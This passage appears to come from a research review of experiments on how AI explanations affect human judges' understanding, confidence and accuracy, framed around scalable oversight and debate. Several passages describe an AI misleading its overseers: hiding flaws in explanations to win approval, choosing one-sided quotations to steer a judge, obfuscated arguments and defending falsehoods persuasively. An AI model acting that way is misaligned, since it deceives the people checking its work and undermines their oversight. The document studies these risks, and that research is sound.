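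Both groups had read the same information, and the topics they rated were unrelated to it, so the searchers' higher ratings can't come from having learned more. Searching raised ratings even when it turned up nothing useful. Fisher concludes that people mistake knowledge they can access for knowledge they have. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the basic result across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

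Searching may also reduce how much people learn. In *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021), people who looked information up learned less of it than people who didn't need to search, but were at least as confident that they knew it.

An AI that answers in full sentences takes even less effort to use than a search engine. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists overrate their understanding, predicts that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get. It adds that people may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one because they trust its source.

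### Explanations from an AI

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI's predictions produce the illusion. Their participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, imagined lending money through an online platform. The AI was a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment and was right on 83% of the loans held back for testing.

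A widely used method called SHAP produced the explanations. It starts from the average risk, here 32%, and adds or subtracts a contribution for each fact about the borrower:

$$\text{predicted risk}=32\%+\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_7,$$

where $\phi_1$ to $\phi_7$ are the contributions of the seven facts the AI used. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took seven percentage points off the risk. Participants saw a table of 16 borrowers, with a fact shaded red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. They could call up other borrowers, or change a made-up borrower's details and watch the prediction move.

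Each explanation was accurate for one borrower, but participants had to work out how the AI behaved in general. This was hard because the same fact could count for more or less depending on the borrower's other characteristics. One participant decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then saw a borrower who didn't fit that rule. Others remembered rules such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered.

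After exploring the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the AI made its predictions. They then took an eight-question test, mostly on what risk the AI would predict for a new borrower, and saw their score. They rated their understanding after each stage. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online. The online group first studied the predictions without explanations.

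| Average rating (1 to 7) | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's felt understanding by about 0.4 points. Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone before showing the explanations, so some of this increase may have been justified. But participants had learned little. On average, they answered 2.85 questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanations.

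Writing an explanation led to a clear drop only in the group with a moderator. These participants spent nearly 11 minutes writing, compared with less than 7 for the online group, and had spent more than twice as long exploring the table. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to yourself corrects overconfidence only if you are willing to make the effort. But the groups were also recruited differently, the moderated one from a university mailing list and the online one from a website that pays people to take part in research. Having someone watch may also make people more modest.

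Taking the test didn't lower ratings in either group, but seeing the score did. This is unsurprising, since most people learned that they had got more than half the questions wrong. An overseer judging answers that nobody can check would never get such a score.

*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment that comes closer to everyday use of a chatbot, with 102 university students and four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. One group asked a customized version of ChatGPT the questions, and it replied with explanations the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same explanations on a screen, and a third received no explanations. All three groups predicted how well they could explain the answer, wrote an explanation, and rated it.

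Ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, dropped most in the chatbot group. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025), a conference poster on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that they fell 0.54 points more in that group than among students who read the same texts directly, and 0.90 points more than among students who received nothing. Ratings therefore fell about 0.36 points more among students who read the texts than among those who received nothing, so more of the chatbot group's extra drop was associated with using the chatbot than with having an explanation to read.

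The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the students who had read the same texts directly, and their explanations scored lower for accuracy with both human graders and computer measures of the text. This makes the drop in ratings harder to interpret, because a larger drop can mean that the students' predictions were too high, that they wrote something worse and noticed, or both. Students may read a chatbot's reply less carefully because they feel they could always ask again, but the experiment doesn't show this. It also doesn't separate the effect of asking from the effect of knowing that an AI wrote the text, since the students who read the texts directly didn't know where the texts came from. Because the chatbot gave prepared replies, the experiment can't show what happens when people question or argue with an answer.

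### Producing an explanation and receiving one

Together, these experiments suggest that people can discover gaps in their understanding by explaining something themselves, but may miss those gaps when someone else explains it. Someone who has to write down how a zipper works gets stuck at the step they don't know. If an AI writes the explanation, it supplies that step, and the reader may never notice that they couldn't have. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* similarly argues that people overrate what they have learned from explanatory videos because they assume that following what happens means understanding the mechanism behind it.

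Producing an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only slightly in Meyers and colleagues' experiments once these included a control group, and barely at all among Chromik and colleagues' online participants. Receiving an explanation does teach people something, so it is often reasonable for them to feel better informed afterwards, but that feeling may grow faster than their knowledge.

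In most conversations with an AI, and in debates between AIs, the judge mainly receives explanations. A judge who disputes an answer usually gives reasons for thinking the AI is wrong. In the 2013 policy experiments, listing reasons didn't lower people's sense of understanding the way explaining how a policy works did. So arguing may not expose the gaps in a judge's knowledge unless the judge also has to explain how something works. Some AI tools at least ask users to work out their own answer before seeing the AI's.

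### Feeling that you understand and believing the answer

The feeling of understanding is different from confidence that an answer is correct. A patient may have no idea how a drug works and still be rightly 95% sure that the doctor has prescribed the right one. A student may follow every step of a proof and still suspect a mistake. A rating of understanding, such as 5 out of 7, isn't a probability, so researchers can't compute its calibration or Brier score.

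In the experiments with zippers, policies and search engines, people also didn't have to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is an overseer's job. Chromik and colleagues came closest, by asking participants how confident they were in each answer. The online group was more confident than the moderated group and less accurate. But participants had to work out what the AI would predict, not whether its prediction was true. Someone could learn to predict an AI's output perfectly without recognizing any of its mistakes.

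The illusion of explanatory depth might still contribute to misplaced confidence in answers. PsyPost's *users of generative ai struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people answered questions with ChatGPT's help and were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Most copied the question into the chat and accepted the reply without much checking. The researchers suggested the illusion as one possible reason, since a fluent and instant explanation can make people feel they have understood. But people who trusted ChatGPT without feeling that they understood anything would have been just as confident.

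## Experiments with written AI explanations

Other experiments have people judge an AI's answers, some right and some wrong, after reading an explanation that they can't question.

### More agreement, right or wrong

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped in these studies, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

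Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation could be highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument prepared by the researchers, who also wrote arguments for the wrong answers.

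On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which beat the AI's own 84%. Adding an explanation made no difference (88%). For both the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations made people about five percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and participants saw the right answer after each question, so they may have learned to ignore the AI.

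One possible remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photos of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people.

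When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. In the groups with a delay or an extra step, this fell to 48%, and the share choosing the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the delay or extra step recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Accuracy across all meals was nearly the same with the extra step (57%) as without it (56%), so the step must have reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right.

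People also rated the versions with an extra step as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for those without one. They trusted these versions slightly less and were slightly less interested in using them, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI more and liked using it more did worse when it was wrong. Designers who choose the format users like best could therefore end up with the one in which users catch the fewest mistakes.

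### What readers infer from the wording

Steyvers and colleagues studied confidence directly by asking participants to read a language model's answer and explanation and estimate the probability that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The comparison shows how much of the information about reliability in those probabilities, which users don't normally see, reaches the reader.

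GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and 122 people read the explanations the models gave by default. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People's confidence was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60.

On the exam questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

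A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording of the models' answers. The answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident when the wording was sure. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, from none to short to long. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

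Because every question appeared with every wording, the wording often expressed high confidence when the model's actual confidence was low. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's real confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were both closer to the model's. This is a simulation, because nobody took part in an experiment where the wording matched throughout. In such an experiment, people might learn that the expressions of uncertainty were informative and pay more attention to them. The method also depends on how accurate the model's own confidence is, and both models that answered exam questions were overconfident.

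Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve people's own answers. A non-expert can know that a model is unsure without knowing the right answer. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Evidence and argument

An AI's explanation usually contains facts and an argument that those facts support its answer. Readers can use the facts to reach a different conclusion, but the argument encourages them to accept the AI's.

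*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with Wikipedia passages as aids to fact-checking. Eighty people each checked 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and intended them to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time.

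People were right on 59% of the claims without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and links to sources separately. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers.

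The next table shows how often people were right in the two experiments.

| Task | What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| | AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| | Paragraphs and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| | AI explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Answering questions | AI answer only | 67% | 22% |
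| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| | Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

For the claims, "right" and "wrong" refer to ChatGPT's one-sided explanation, even in groups that didn't see it. Each of these groups had only 16 people, so small differences between them mean little. The figures on Theta's errors are low partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

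In both experiments, the explanation helped most when the AI was right and hurt when the AI was wrong, while the evidence helped in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered people's accuracy on Theta's errors by nine points, which erased nearly all of the gain from the sources.

Explanations for both sides prevented the harm from ChatGPT's errors, but people's accuracy fell 14 points where ChatGPT was right. Weighting accuracy in the two cases by how often ChatGPT was right gives about 69% overall, no better than with the paragraphs. This format resembles a debate in which each side gives one speech. When people explained their decisions, 42% of their reasons were about which side was more convincing. In another 27%, they noticed that both explanations led to the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was told to defend. An AI that was better at defending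 falsehoods wouldn't give judges that clue.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read explanations, whether for one side or both, were less confident than people who read the paragraphs. This was true whether their judgements were right or wrong, so hearing both sides did not make people doubt their wrong judgements selectively. When confidence was converted to a scale from 0 to 1, people who had some form of help still averaged above 0.6 when they were wrong.

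Sources and explanations both made people more confident in the Theta experiment. When Theta was wrong, average confidence was 4.9 out of 7 with the answer alone, 5.5 with an explanation and 5.4 with sources. Sources also made people more accurate on these questions, but they still got two thirds of them wrong. Explanations made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people who saw only its answer said they were likely to ask one, compared with 28% of those who also read an explanation. This could weaken live questioning as a safeguard, since people may ask least when an explanation has already satisfied them.

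The benefit of sources depended partly on people opening them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who clicked on one were right 37% of the time and people who didn't were right 24% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because careful or suspicious people click more. Some participants took the links themselves as a sign that Theta was credible.

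Readers can sometimes catch a bad explanation without any outside evidence. In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions weren't planted, so the difference may be due to the three questions they appeared in. But Si and colleagues also found that people notice contradictions. When people with only an explanation correctly rejected it, 41% of their reasons mentioned that it contradicted itself. Readers can't depend on catching errors this way, because a more capable AI will probably contradict itself less often.

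### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested these ideas on a task that AI companies give to human raters. They asked people to check sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%.

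People have little to add when the AI is so much better, so Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. It was right on only about 60% of these, and unaided people did better. The researchers divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the fact-checker, and the others saw different parts of its output.

Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the AI was right and 64% when it was wrong, slightly above the unaided raters' 61.5%. Search results and quotations alone were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy over the whole set.

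Because the study tested nine forms of help, the one success might be luck ($p=0.023$). Jain and colleagues ran this version again with 264 raters, who were 75% accurate, compared with 73% the first time, but this run had no unaided group for comparison. They then combined the raters' majority verdict on the low-confidence sentences with the AI's verdict on all the others. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the AI alone or the same combination with unaided raters (89.3%). Such results are unusual. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together often do worse than one of them alone.

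Another group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters did about as well as unaided ones whether the AI was right or wrong, so seeing opposing arguments prevented over-reliance but did little to improve accuracy.

In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with the verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Perhaps the practised raters could already find good evidence themselves.

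The fact-checker also wasn't designed to mislead anyone, and its quotations were guaranteed to match the web pages word for word. An AI steering the judge toward a particular verdict could choose accurate quotations that all supported it, as a debater can. Leaving out the verdict removes one source of pressure on the judge, but the AI still selects what the judge sees.

### Newer models

Larger experiments in 2026 found much the same pattern. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether someone had a high income or whether a student had passed a course. GPT-4o gave a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. It was right for roughly two thirds of the students and three quarters of the incomes. People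 with explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, but they followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though they learned the true answer after every case.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested tasks much closer to an overseer's. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one version, raters chose from up to three possible answers written by Anthropic's Sonnet model, shown in random order with a short rationale for each. In another, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, and raters could edit what it had filled in. Three raters judged each item, and the researchers took the most common answer.

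| | Overall accuracy | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among Sonnet's answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Editing Gemini's partial answers | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The table compares unaided raters with those who had the AI's help. Raters with help did better where the AI was right, by 7 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, but they corrected far fewer of its errors, so overall accuracy hardly changed. For unsafe detailed plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini, while it rose for safe plans.

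Listing alternatives did little to help people reject the AI's first choice when it was wrong. On the lie-detection task, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's first choice. Either Sonnet's rationales for wrong answers were more convincing, or the same features of the question misled both people and the AI.

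Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may account for some of the results. They also classified the AI as right or wrong by the answer it gave on its own, which wasn't always the advice the raters saw. Even so, with both kinds of help, raters' accuracy dropped sharply on the questions the AI got wrong. The raters who edited Gemini's answers were also more confident. When the researchers combined people and AI by taking the more confident verdict, they used these raters' answers more often than unaided raters' answers, but the combination was no more accurate.

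### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The main reason not to generalize from these failures is that they come from tasks where checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the chance of a mistake. If so, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy enough.

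Five studies with 731 people used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, people with the highlighted path accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the AI's choice. On mazes 50 squares wide, where finding the exit unaided was hard, they accepted fewer.

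The format of the explanation also mattered. When the same path was written out in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many of the AI's errors as they did with no explanation, because following the words through the maze took too much effort. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and they had practised with feedback beforehand, so some may simply have learned that a blue path meant a wrong answer.

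People also checked more when they were paid more for correct answers. They accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Many of the other experiments used online workers on modest pay, so they may overstate how often a professional overseer would accept an AI's errors without checking.

Fok and Weld (2023) went further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification regardless of the explanation. This fits the experiment with incomes and exam results, where participants already had the facts and no argument from them could prove that a particular student had passed. It also fits the benefit of sources and quotations in fact-checking, where one sentence from a reliable page may be enough to settle whether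 a claim is true.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compared two kinds of reasoning task. In the first, 27 people did visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing picture in a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

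The second task used a selection of LSAT questions, of which the AI, GPT-5, answered 60% correctly. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also read its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI itself. The explanations made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They increased agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89%, and the share of the AI's errors that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%.

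An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. This may be why explanations helped with LSAT questions but not with the visual puzzles. It can't be the whole reason, because the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had prepared for LSAT questions were much less effective in the same experiment (55.5%). Those were at most two sentences long and may have left out steps that readers needed to check. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Even the readers of GPT-5's explanations missed more than half of its errors.

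*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from an AI that uses several kinds of data, also found a benefit, but a much smaller one. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and did not measurably reduce people's ability to override wrong advice. The evidence for any benefit barely reached statistical significance.

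The maze experiments also depend on wrong answers coming with explanations whose flaws are easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues made the simulated AI's false paths always cross a wall so that faulty explanations wouldn't confuse the results. But training an AI to win approval would reward it for hiding such flaws. Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments in which even an expert opponent couldn't locate the error. Finding such an explanation easy to follow would give a reader no more reason to trust its conclusion.

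## Experiments in which people question one AI

Questioning an AI might expose errors that a fluent written explanation hides, and the results of an early experiment were encouraging.

### Better than the person or the AI alone

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which an AI is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the AI without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used questions with known answers, so they didn't need the experts.

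Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each, which was not enough time to read the story. They could chat freely with an AI assistant that had the full text. A separate group of four people worked on each kind of question, answering 100 with the AI's help and then another 100 without it.

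| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, reasoning step by step | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |

People with the AI's help scored about ten points higher than the AI alone, even when the AI reasoned step by step and used the most promising of 20 attempts.

People's average confidence also rose with the AI, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. The increase on the stories was justified, because people had been underconfident without the AI and their confidence with it nearly matched their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from slightly below accuracy to slightly above it, and the calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 percentage points.

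Agreement between participants was a poor guide to accuracy. Bowman and colleagues combined the four people's answers by multiplying their probabilities, which treats each person's opinion as independent. The combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. All four people had asked the same AI, so they could all pick up the same mistake.

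Bowman and colleagues don't consider the method good enough for high-stakes use, partly because participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked, something an overseer usually can't do. The researchers left out the best of the original five people in each group, who had scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories without help. Someone that good may gain nothing from the AI, so the results are weak evidence about whether its help can fail.

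### Deferring when unsure

The gains could have come from skilful questioning, or from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how far this would get them. Suppose someone knows 43% of the exam answers and guesses among the four options on the others. They will score 57%, as people did alone. If they instead accept the AI's answer whenever they don't know, and the AI is right on 57% of those questions, their accuracy is

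$$0.43+0.57\times0.57\approx 0.75,$$

which is what people scored with the AI. The same calculation for the stories gives about 72%, five points less than people scored. It assumes that people always know when they know, and that the AI does no worse on the questions they find hard. Both assumptions are generous, so the calculation shows only that deference could explain the exam results.

The conversations offer some support for this explanation. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed them and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both data sets, people who sent more than one message were less likely to be right, as were people who reset the conversation at least once. On the stories, conversation length made no difference.

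This doesn't show that questioning the AI made people less accurate, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. But if persistent questioning had produced most of the gains, we would expect some sign of it in the longer conversations. The stories are different because participants could check the AI's claims against the text, which may be why they did better there than they would have by simply deferring to the AI.

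### When people know little themselves

Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that participants' own knowledge would help little. The 192 participants answered questions about surgery, law and Lojban, and were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI, barely better than a coin toss. GPT-3.5, the AI they questioned, got three of each person's four questions right when asked directly. Participants could not use the internet and spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Their instructions included the questioning techniques that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants.

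After the conversation, the probability people gave to the AI's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, and the probability they gave to the right answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75. These estimates come from a statistical model that averages log odds, which gives extra weight to very confident answers. People's final accuracy was 71%, significantly lower than the AI's 75%. Talking to the AI made them much more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying its direct answers.

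The conversations helped people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, a conversation multiplied the odds people gave to the AI's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. People therefore became more confident in wrong answers too, whereas an ideal conversation would have made them less confident in those.

Participants ended up right in 72 (38%) of the 192 conversations about a question that the AI had got wrong. Tossing a coin would have given about 96. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out why these participants had succeeded. In 20 of them, the AI had consistently supported the right answer during the conversation. Six participants had learned nothing useful, four seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one already knew the answer, and one had broken the rules by using an outside source.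 In the other 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants had drawn contradictions out of the AI, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both.

Half of the participants had first read two short arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. This made them more cautious, and the odds they gave the AI's answer grew by a factor of about 3, compared with 5 for the others. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. There was clearer statistical evidence that they were right more often when the AI was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that test in advance. They showed no clear loss of accuracy when the AI was right.

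Despite this, the people who read both arguments had the worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329), apparently because they deferred less to an AI that was usually right. In an example with invented numbers, one judge always gives the AI's answer a probability of 80%, and another, who has read both sides, always gives it 60%. The table uses the form of the Brier score that counts one answer.

| | Judge at 80% | Judge at 60% |
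|---|---|---|
| Score when the AI is right | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Score when the AI is wrong | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Average if the AI is right 75% of the time | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Average if the AI is right 50% of the time | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The cautious judge does much better when the AI is wrong, but the AI is wrong on only a quarter of the questions. On the rest, the cautious judge loses a little each time, and these losses add up to more than the gain. With an AI that is right half the time, the cautious judge scores higher. Recchia and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold where the AI is less reliable.

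Half of the participants knew they could earn an extra £6 if GPT-3.5 became at least ten points more accurate by imitating their way of questioning. Knowing this made no measurable difference to their answers. The incentive was rather indirect, since it didn't reward participants for getting their own questions right.

### Checking the AI's answer online

Participants in the first experiment may not have tried very hard, and the AI itself was their only source for checking its answers. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had already done well on a small version of the task, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. These participants couldn't question the AI. They read a written answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using any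 other AI.

Participants gave a probability before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after doing their research. Reading the answer made them more confident in it, and the research increased their confidence further, on average, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in a later wave, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every question they got right.

Someone who interprets evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a false answer, but on average their confidence in false answers should fall as they learn more. Recchia and colleagues attribute their participants' growing confidence in false answers to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

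One of the Lojban questions asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed by a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, but the AI's explanation also translated the opening words, which were the same in both. Someone who looked up those opening words would find that the AI was right about them and might trust it more, without learning anything about which option was correct.

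Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. The AI may have got some questions wrong because the easiest sources to find are misleading. If so, people who had never seen its answer might have made the same mistakes. The research did provide some useful information, since people moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. People were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Those with the list moved just as far towards the AI's wrong answers as those without it, and slightly less far towards its right ones. They did significantly worse in the first wave of 67 people, but there was no difference in the second wave, which had the bonus and different instructions.

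Some of the questions on these lists were a waste of time. For the funeral sentence, the first two suggestions were to look up *klaku* and *krixa*, which participants needed to do, but the third was to check the opening words. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Another ten people did the same research without the AI and were right 73% of the time. For the average participant, reading an answer from an AI that was right 75% of the time apparently added almost nothing to 20 minutes of searching. But this group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random.

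The scores of these ten people varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who had the AI's answer but no list. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. If each answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The narrower spread of 4 points suggests that people with the AI's answers were mostly right and wrong on the same questions, as they would be if they were deferring to it. The AI may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones.

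Recchia and colleagues conclude that, in oversight more generally, judges who already know or can guess an AI's answer may lean towards it before any debate or questioning begins. For example, someone checking whether an AI is telling the truth about its own goals can easily guess what it will say.

### Asking an AI about its reasons

People in those experiments asked about the subject of the question, but people can also ask an AI why it made a particular prediction. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether such explanations work better as a conversation. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Its 306 participants each decided whether ten people should get a loan, based on eleven facts such as income and credit history. For each applicant, they made a decision alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI was right about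 seven of the ten applicants.

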